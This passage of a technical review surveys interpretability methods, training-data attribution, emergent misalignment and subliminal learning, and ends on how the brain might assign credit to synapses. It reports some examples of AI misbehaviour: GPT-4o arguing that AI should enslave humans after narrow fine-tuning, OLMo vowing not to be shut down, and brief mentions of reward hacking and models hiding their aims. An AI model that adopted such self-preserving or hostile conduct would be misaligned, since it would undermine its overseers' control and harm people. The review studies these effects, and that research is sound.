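The three studies used different models and matching rules, so the rows differ in more than size. But agreement also fell as size increased across the three rows from a single study.

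The features that fail to reappear seem to matter less. In the GPT-2 experiment, many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features responded mostly to surface details such as word fragments, and removing them did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable features. As a group, however, they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. The autoencoders divided that region differently each time, so a single unstable feature is partly an arbitrary choice of axis.

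*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey, lists further problems. Some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and a broad feature can split into several narrow ones as the autoencoder grows.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, so it can show which features are present but not how the network computed them. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation by learning to predict a feedforward block's output from its input, using sparse features. The feedforward block is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately.

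Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version that the AI company Anthropic uses. In this "cross-layer" transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. Training minimizes

Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖wₗᵢ‖ aₗᵢ)

Here yₗ is the real output of the block in layer l, and ŷₗ is the transcoder's prediction. aₗᵢ is the activation of feature i, and wₗᵢ contains all of that feature's output weights. The constants λ and c control the penalty. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is roughly a count of active features.

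Replacing every feedforward block with the transcoder gives a more readable but less accurate model. For an 18-layer language model, a transcoder with 10 million features had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. On test prompts where the original model was right but not very confident, the replacement chose the same next token half the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

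To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each block's output back in as an "error node" and hold the attention weights between positions fixed. The output then matches the original exactly, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. An attribution graph maps these contributions.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorized a similar sentence, or it could first identify the state and then its capital, and the graph contained both kinds of route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group together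 promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin".

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the group promoting capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group promoting capitals, the model's completions were no longer capitals.

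They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state, since the prompt still mentioned only Dallas. The experiment does not show how much the direct route normally contributes, or whether the model answers all questions of this kind this way.

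Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61% of the influence on the output came from the input tokens through features alone, and the rest passed through error nodes.

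Simplifying a graph enough to read it removes more information. In one example, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 reduced its completeness score, the share of important inputs it accounts for, from 87% to 58%. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

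The graphs also don't show why attention reads from one position rather than another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the crucial step, in which attention selects that token because it follows a matching "Aunt".

### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network whose mechanisms are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each table to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

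The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at a chosen level. A node is a single unit or channel through which the model reads or writes information, and removing one means fixing it at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss.

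One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detected an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another was positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention used the first signal to find the mark and copied the second to the end of the string, where its sign determined the closing mark. The circuit performed the task almost perfectly with every other node fixed at its average. Removing only the nodes in the circuits severely impaired performance.

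Another circuit determined whether to close a list with one bracket or two, using an "open bracket" signal averaged over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long nested list would dilute this average and cause the model to close the list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is closer to explaining a capability than the string example, because the circuit let the researchers predict an error on inputs unlike the ones used to find it.

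Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. For a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The researchers do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

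They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with simple maps to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. This preliminary result suggests that the two models represent the type of mark in corresponding ways, but it doesn't show that they use the same circuit.

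According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), many of the surviving weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary networks but divides up their weights instead of their activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u vᵀ

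Each piece responds to one direction, v, in the incoming activations and produces output along one direction, u. An early version of the idea needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more practical, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a complete small language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

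For every token, an additional network estimates how important each piece is, from 0 to 1. Training favours explanations with few important pieces and requires the output to stay the same when the unimportant pieces are weakened or removed in any combination. Removing them all at once would be too easy a test, because two pieces can cancel each other. Removing both then changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so an explanation has to include both. The method therefore tries random combinations and searches for the most damaging ones.

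The decomposition had 9,972 active pieces, of which about 205 were important for a typical token. With all the pieces in place, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important pieces, it rose to 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12% of its training computation. The later stages of training reduce the loss slowly, so even this small rise corresponds to a large share of training. The decomposition withstood a short search for damaging combinations of pieces but not a long one. After 20 search steps, its predictions differed from the original's by 0.8 on a standard measure (KL divergence), and after 160 steps by 25.

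In return, the method can explain parts of attention that attribution graphs treat as fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues found two pieces that together made the model attend to recent tokens. These pieces worked across several attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, so studying one head at a time would have shown only part of the mechanism. When the researchers allowed the method more pieces, the number of active ones stayed about the same, whereas transcoders kept splitting their features. However, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a more scalable variant, reports that the original method produces uninterpretable pieces in larger models.

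### Readable units in the largest models

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, Goodfire, 2026) questions whether any of this untangling is necessary. It argues that the field misread the original evidence for superposition, and that most individual units are now understandable in models with up to trillions of weights. In the image classifier that first suggested the problem, almost no units in the last layer had a clear role. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them did. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, with each unit's positive and negative activations counted as separate poles.

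A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this argument. It reports that the hidden units of feedforward blocks are sparse, predictable, and easy to describe briefly. Tests of the written descriptions included using them to simulate a unit's activity and to compose inputs that would activate it. Some units still have more than one role, such as a unit for Colorado with a rare second role for tornadoes.

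These findings may be compatible with the overlapping token directions from the previous section, because those measurements concern the output layer, while the Goodfire work concerns hidden units inside the blocks.

Reactions to the essay varied widely. In the review *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls the essay an important advance but rejects the idea that it nearly solves interpretability. thezvi also points out that the two figures in a widely repeated claim, that the share of interpretable units jumped from 1.7% to 90%, are not comparable. Even a correct label for every unit would not explain how thousands of units combine to write a working program.

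Anthropic's interpretability work has moved towards less detailed descriptions and more immediate uses. A July 2026 summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes a small set of representations that Claude can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. One reason is that newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may catch fewer problems.

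*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how models do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. It lists complete understanding and practical safety work among six research directions, and proposes a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims. It also says it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the dangerous failures that ordinary testing misses.

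### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against mechanistic interpretability as a whole in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking individual molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and they argue that if a paragraph could explain its behaviour, a far smaller model should have been enough. They add that a short explanation would leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

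Hendrycks and Hiscott add that interpretability research has a poor record. For example, one popular method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same results after researchers had randomized some of the network's layers. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study and control patterns of activity across many units, without first explaining each part.

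The coverage figures support much of this criticism. Lindsey and colleagues themselves say their most consistent finding is the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. The computation that a method leaves unexplained could also include the unusual cases that matter most for safety.

But simple explanations don't always miss unusual cases, since the bracket circuit led researchers to one. An explanation of a single output can also be much shorter than an explanation of the whole model. In the decomposed language model, about 2% of the active pieces mattered for a typical token. However, both results come from small models, and even for a four-layer model, the complete list of pieces is far longer than a paragraph.

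*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse models, defends the goal of fully understanding networks. It argues that behaviour alone may not distinguish a trustworthy model from one that is hiding its aims, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why it works now. The essay compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions about a program at once.

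According to the essay, progress is also measurable. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen entire attention heads and left out the feedforward blocks. The weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. The comparison somewhat favours the new work, because the earlier researchers had to explain an existing model, while the later ones could train a more readable one. The essay acknowledges this, and also that existing methods all score zero on the strictest tests of understanding its author can devise.

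According to one reply to the essay, full human understanding is unattainable because no person could hold all the detail that a model contains. Even a fully reliable answer to one question requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. When a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes it harder to tell what the removed part did. The reply still supports much of the research, but not the promise of a complete account.

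Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify the assumption behind this disagreement. They require an explanation to match a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. People can produce such explanations only if networks learn methods that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that networks do so the principle of explanatory optimism. They present it as a conjecture, and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true. People can understand the method that networks learn for modular addition, but it uses waves that were familiar mathematics long before anyone found them in a network.

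## Tracing a behaviour back to the training that produced it

Backpropagation starts from a training example and computes how each weight should change. Data attribution is the reverse problem of finding which training examples are responsible for something a trained model does, such as giving a wrong date. An engineer could use the answer to remove bad data or check whether a test question had leaked into the training set.

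The simplest approach is to search the training data for the words in the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes OLMoTrace, a tool that finds the longest word-for-word matches between an output and trillions of tokens of training text. This works well for memorized passages. But a matching passage may not have affected the output, and an example can influence an output without sharing any of its wording, so other methods use gradients.

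### The effect of one example on another

A gradient step on example A changes the weights by −η g_A, where g_A is the gradient of the loss on A and η is the step size. For a small step, the loss on another example B then changes by approximately

−η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the results. Training on A also improves B if the dot product is positive, and makes B worse if it is negative.

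Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the products, with both weights starting at zero. Example A has inputs of 1 and 1 and a target of 2. The output is 0, so the error is −2 and the gradient is (−2, −2). Example B has inputs of 1 and 0 and a target of 1, which gives a gradient of (−1, 0). The dot product of the two gradients is 2, so a step of 0.1 on A should lower the loss on B by 0.2. The step actually moves both weights to 0.2, and the loss on B falls from 0.5 to 0.32, a drop of 0.18. If B had a target of −1, the dot product would be −2 and the step would raise B's loss. For an example with inputs of 1 and −1, the gradient's dot product with A's would be zero, and the step would not change the output.

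The TracIn method extends this estimate to a whole training run by adding the dot products from several saved checkpoints, each multiplied by the step size. The total is approximate because the checkpoints are only a sample of the run, and because a step on A also alters every later update. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, not Adam.

### Removing an example

Influence functions, a tool from statistics that researchers adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate how a trained network would differ if its training data had not contained A. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average loss over n examples, so their gradients cancel. Taking away A's share leaves a gradient of −g_A/n, and the weights have to move until the gradient is zero again. If they move by Δw, the gradient changes by H Δw, where H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient for each weight changes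 as each weight changes. The new balance therefore requires

H Δw = g_A/n

and the loss on B rises by approximately

(1/n) g_Bᵀ H⁻¹ g_A

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for how steeply the loss over all the training data rises as each weight moves from its current value. Suppose the gradients g_A and g_B are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the loss has a curvature of 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, with no interaction between them. The plain dot product is 2 + 1 = 3, mostly from the first weight. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, mostly from the second weight. Removing A would hardly move the first weight, because the loss rises steeply when that weight changes. With 1,000 training examples, removing A would raise the loss on B by about 0.0025.

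*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that large networks usually violate the assumptions behind this formula. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may not curve upward in every direction. For example, it is flat in any direction that changes two successive weights but not their product. At a minimum, a Hessian with a flat direction has no inverse.

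The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the curvature, but this changes what the formula estimates. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one such corrected formula describes a network trained with slightly more or less emphasis on A while being kept close to its original weights and predictions. This is different from training the network without A.

The Hessian is also too large to compute, because a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries. A common approximation, K-FAC, ignores the entries that pair weights from different layers and replaces each layer's remaining table of entries with two smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it stores two million numbers instead of a trillion.

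### A new model or this particular one

Asking how a model would behave without a particular training example can mean two things. It can mean how the model would behave, on average, if it were retrained without the example from new random weights, or how this particular model would have behaved if the same run, with the same starting weights and data order, had left the example out. Biderman and colleagues, who call for a science of training dynamics, warn that researchers often confuse the two. The answers can differ because examples seen late in a run tend to have more influence, so an example may matter greatly to one run and less to another that used it earlier.

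The first question has no single answer, because even retraining on identical data gives a range of models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore estimate how removing an example would change the whole range. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A method that measured only the average would have ranked this point too low. They also prove that influence functions approximate the effect of an example over a sufficiently long training run, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. This may explain why influence functions are useful even where their original derivation fails.

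*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the exact rate at which a model's output changes as a training example gets more or less weight. The method fixes every random choice in training, so the final model depends only on the data. It then applies the chain rule backward through all the updates of the run, much as backpropagation applies it through the layers of a network.

Researchers tested the method by removing a random 1% of the training data, training again, and comparing the real losses with the predicted ones. They repeated this for many random subsets and measured the rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the results in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance. It was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The predictions were less accurate when 20% of the data was removed, because even an exact rate of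 change gives accurate predictions only for small changes.

To explain each output, the method has to go back through the whole training run, which takes as much computation as three to five training runs. It also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which sometimes means altering the training procedure.

### Accuracy against retraining

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined methods that also follow one particular training run but need less computation. They removed one example from one update, continued training as before, and measured the effect on the final model. Existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, although the models had been trained with AdamW. Accounting for AdamW's running averages raised the correlation between predicted and measured effects for GPT-2 from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending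 on the learning rate. Each later update adds a small error, so the remaining error grew with the number of updates after the removed example. It also grew with the learning rate.

Tracing a behaviour back to pretraining is harder still. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) trains small add-ons that shift a model's outputs as training on a particular subset of the data would, then works out which individual examples best explain the shifts. This avoids computing gradients with respect to the model's own weights. It was the most accurate of the methods compared on pretraining, but its correlations were below 0.2.

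| Study | Training | Data removed or varied | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | fine-tuning, 2 billion weights | random 1% | 0.97 |
| Deng and colleagues | continued training of GPT-2 | one example from one update | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Deng and colleagues | fine-tuning, 1 billion weights | one example from one update | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Dagli and colleagues | pretraining, 0.3 to 1.4 billion weights | subsets of the data | 0.16 to 0.18 |

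The rows report different measurements, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But the high scores come from further training of existing models, while models learn most of what they know in pretraining.

Researchers have applied attribution to much larger models, where retraining to check the results would be impractical. Mlodozeniec and colleagues mention influence functions for language models with 52 billion weights. Dagli and colleagues include examples from a model with 32 billion weights and from OLMo-2-7B, an open model with seven billion. Given a prompt about humans trying to shut it down, OLMo continued with a vow not to be stopped. Their method traced this to advice for federal contractors on a US government shutdown. The link could be real, since both texts concern shutdowns, or it could be a superficial match of words.

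### Which sentences teach a fact?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution methods by controlling the training data. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained second versions without sentences that had a certain property, such as stating a particular fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences had evidently enabled the first model to answer these questions, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

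The results depended on the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the right construction. For reflexive words such as "himself", at most 30% did, although a simple search for matching words found the right examples perfectly. For facts, the figure was at most 35%, and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

Some training examples that look wrongly identified may have influenced the model. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". Of the top examples for facts from Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on well-covered facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model could still reach many of the answers without them. Removing sentences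 about one fact could even help with another. Without sentences about Warsaw, for instance, a model could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital because it had lost a competing answer.

Repetition also makes tracing harder. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one changes almost nothing, even though the model learned the fact from all of them together. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion weights on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents contained each fact. With one document per fact, a popular method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10% of them.

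Part of the problem comes from the loss. The usual gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so the tokens that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing, and less relevant tokens dominate the result. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, plain gradient dot products found 1% of the correct documents before these changes and 100% after.

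Even with this improvement, it is unclear what the scores mean for larger training runs. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data. It is also hard to choose what to trace, since a trait such as dishonesty appears across many outputs. *Concept Influence* (2026) therefore traces a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait, instead of the loss on one example.

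### Narrow training that changes general conduct

Attribution works backward from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. Predicting behaviour from the training data is harder, as Betley and colleagues found in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. The training examples dealt only with code, but the model also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

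*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure better indicates how widespread the change was, since researchers may select questions that show an effect clearly. The training did not reward these answers, unlike in reward hacking, where the unwanted behaviour raises the score.

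When the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model still learned to produce the vulnerable code, but the context gave it an innocent purpose. Explaining the misalignment therefore requires looking at the context of the training examples as well as their target outputs.

Later work reproduced the effect in many settings. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning can change the weights only in a very restricted way.

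That restricted form of training is called LoRA. It leaves each original weight table W₀ fixed and learns an addition made from two thin tables:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The constant α scales the addition, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. A rank-1 addition has one input direction and one output direction, so it is a single piece of the kind that parameter decomposition uses, and it was enough to produce emergent misalignment.

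One explanation is that the model already had a general representation of a harmful character, which the narrow training activated. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that a model's activations before fine-tuning contained a small set of directions shared across four unrelated kinds of training data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them without any fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

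These two interventions are good evidence that the directions help cause the behaviour. But removing the same directions from the weight gradients instead had essentially no effect, and misalignment was still 26.6%. Finding these directions in the activations therefore did not identify a part of the update that researchers could simply delete to prevent the behaviour.

The outcome was also partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, other researchers have used directions for traits such as malice to flag harmful training data in advance. Researchers developed these tools after the discovery, when they knew which traits to look for. With an open model, anyone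 can record every gradient of such a run, but each gradient concerns only the loss on the narrow task. Researchers still do not know why the change spreads so broadly.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning, even though a text search of the fine-tuning data would have found no mention of cats.

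They also proved a theorem about how such a transfer can happen. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step that lowers some loss, such as a measure of how far the model is from preferring cats. If the student then takes one sufficiently small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that same loss, measured on the student, usually falls and, to a first approximation, cannot rise.

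The reason is visible in the dot product. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights and J the table of rates at which the outputs on the chosen inputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J d. If the student reduces the squared difference with step size α, its weights change by

Δw = α Jᵀ J d

so d · Δw = α ‖J d‖². A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. Since d points directly down the gradient of the teacher's loss, the student's step lowers that loss too, unless the teacher's outputs on these inputs have not changed.

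In the two-weight model from the start of this section, a student can learn a teacher's behaviour on one example from an input that looks unrelated to it. A step of 0.05 on example A moves both of the teacher's weights from 0 to 0.1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and never sees A. It trains on the teacher's output for inputs of 2 and −1, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The student's own output is 0, so its gradient is (−0.2, 0.1), and a step of 0.5 changes its weights by 0.1 and −0.05. The second weight moves away from the teacher's value, but the student's output on A still rises from 0 to 0.05, closer to the target.

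The theorem does not give the size of the effect, and it covers only a single step with shared starting weights. The experiments with language models go beyond it because the student takes many steps on sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full output probabilities, and the teacher's preference comes from an instruction instead of a change in its weights.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the transfer fragile in the open models they tested. Using Qwen2.5-7B, they trained students on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for wolves, then measured the share of answers to questions about animals that contained the word "wolf". The share was 8.9% before training, 50.4% after training with LoRA at rank 32, and only 10.3% at rank 512. Other animals peaked at different ranks, a preference for dolphins never transferred, and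 fine-tuning all the weights eliminated the effect.

The transfer also depended on the prompt that came before the question. A student trained at rank 8 with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. For students trained with the Qwen prompt to favour cats or eagles, Nief and colleagues switched on the learned additions only at the tokens of the name "Qwen", and this restored most of the effect. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer.

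The evidence in the data is equally easy to overlook. Nief and colleagues cite work that traced the transfer to "divergent tokens", the places in the number lists where teacher and student would have predicted different digits. Excluding these tokens from training removed the effect. A researcher could record the student's gradient for each of those digits without learning that training on them would change which animal the student names as its favourite.

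## How the cortex might assign credit to synapses

A synapse in the cortex can respond only to the activity of the two neurons it connects and to chemical or electrical signals that reach it, so a learning rule for the brain can use only that information.

### Objections to backpropagation in the brain

After Rumelhart and colleagues popularized backpropagation in 1986, critics argued that a brain could not run it. The best known were Stephen Grossberg, in 1987, and Francis Crick, in 1989.

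Their main objection was to the feedback. Backpropagation sends errors backward through the same weights that carried activity forward, but a synapse normally passes signals in only one direction. Feedback in the brain therefore has to travel through other synapses, which would need the same strengths as the forward ones. Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Crick noted that backpropagation, taken literally, requires information to travel rapidly back along each axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. Axons do transport substances backward, but orders of magnitude too slowly, according to *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016). Guerguiev and colleagues also point out that early visual areas would need precise information about billions of synapses in other parts of the brain.

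Errors can also be negative, which a firing rate cannot directly represent. A neuron could signal positive errors by firing above a baseline rate and negative errors by firing below it. But errors approach zero as learning succeeds, and random variation in the firing rate can then flip the sign of the signal. Guerguiev and colleagues argue that such a neuron would perform worse as learning progressed, because synapses would strengthen when they should weaken.

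Timing is another difficulty. Backpropagation completes a forward pass, stores the activations, and then sends errors back without changing them. Cortical neurons receive input from both directions all the time, and feedback changes their activity. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) points out that by the time an error arrives, the activity it refers to may be gone.

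*The neural coding framework for learning generative models* adds that each neuron would need access to the slope of its own response function, the φ′ in the backward equation. Critics also cite Dale's law, under which a neuron's outgoing synapses either all excite or all inhibit, whereas ordinary training lets individual weights change sign.

### Why a broadcast reward is slow

The classic local rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together:

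Δw = η × (incoming activity) × (receiving activity)

This rule uses no information about errors. In the earlier network with weights of 0.5 and 2, it would change the first weight in the same way if the second weight were −2, although the correct change would then have the opposite sign.

In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) trained the hidden layers of a digit-recognition network with a Hebbian rule. The hidden units became highly selective, but many responded to something like the average image of a digit, and some responded to more than one digit. The network classified images poorly because nothing directed the hidden layers to learn the distinctions needed for classification.

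One remedy is to multiply the Hebbian change by a third factor, such as a chemical signal released when a reward is larger than expected. Every neuron receives the same scalar signal. As with weight perturbation, each neuron therefore also gets credit for the effects of all the others, and this problem gets worse as the network grows. Lillicrap and colleagues compared a fast version of such a rule with backpropagation on a simple function-fitting task. Backpropagation quickly brought the loss close to zero, but the reward rule learned slowly. The chemicals also diffuse slowly and over wide areas.

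A vectorized signal, which gives each neuron its own value, avoids this contamination. The proposals below all deliver one, but by different routes.

### Random feedback that becomes useful

Lillicrap and colleagues showed that feedback does not need to copy the forward weights. In their method, feedback alignment, errors travel back through random weights that never change. For a network with one hidden layer and no bending function, the updates are

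ΔW₀ = η B e xᵀ  and  ΔW = η e hᵀ

Here x is the input, h is the hidden activity, and e is the target minus the output. W₀ holds the weights into the hidden layer, W holds the weights out of it, and B holds the random feedback weights. Backpropagation would use Wᵀ in place of B.

At first, the signal B e is roughly at right angles to the correct one, so it carries almost no useful information. It becomes useful once the angle falls below 90 degrees, or equivalently when eᵀWBe is positive. Since B is fixed, the angle can fall only if the forward weights W change to resemble Bᵀ.

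A chain of two forward weights shows why they do. Suppose the input, the target and the feedback weight are all 1, and the step size is 0.5. The second forward weight starts negative, opposite in sign to the feedback weight.

| Updates | First weight | Second weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.13 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

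The first update raises the first weight, which makes the output worse because the second weight is negative. But it also makes the hidden activity positive. The second weight changes by the error times this activity. Both are positive, so the second weight rises until it has the same sign as the feedback.

With a target of −1, the error and the hidden activity would both be negative, so their product would still be positive and the second weight would take the same values. The error first changes the hidden activity and then multiplies it, so the error's sign cancels and the feedback weight determines the sign of the update. In a larger network, training repeatedly on one example moves W in a direction roughly proportional to e eᵀBᵀ, which brings W closer to Bᵀ.

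In the simulations, the angle between the random signal and the correct one shrank quickly but never reached zero. The networks still learned about as fast as with backpropagation. They also continued to perform well when the researchers randomly deleted half of the connections in each direction, leaving only a quarter of the neuron pairs connected both ways.

Nøkland (2016) simplified the wiring further in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by sending the output error straight to each hidden layer through that layer's own random weights. This worked almost as well as backpropagation in fully connected networks on two small image datasets.

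Both methods solve weight transport but still need a separate pathway for signed errors. Ordinary feedback alignment also works less well as networks get deeper, according to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*.

### Learning from a change in activity

Neurons may not need to transmit errors. In *Backpropagation and the brain*, Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues (2020) propose that cortical feedback changes the ordinary activity of neurons, and that synapses learn from that change.

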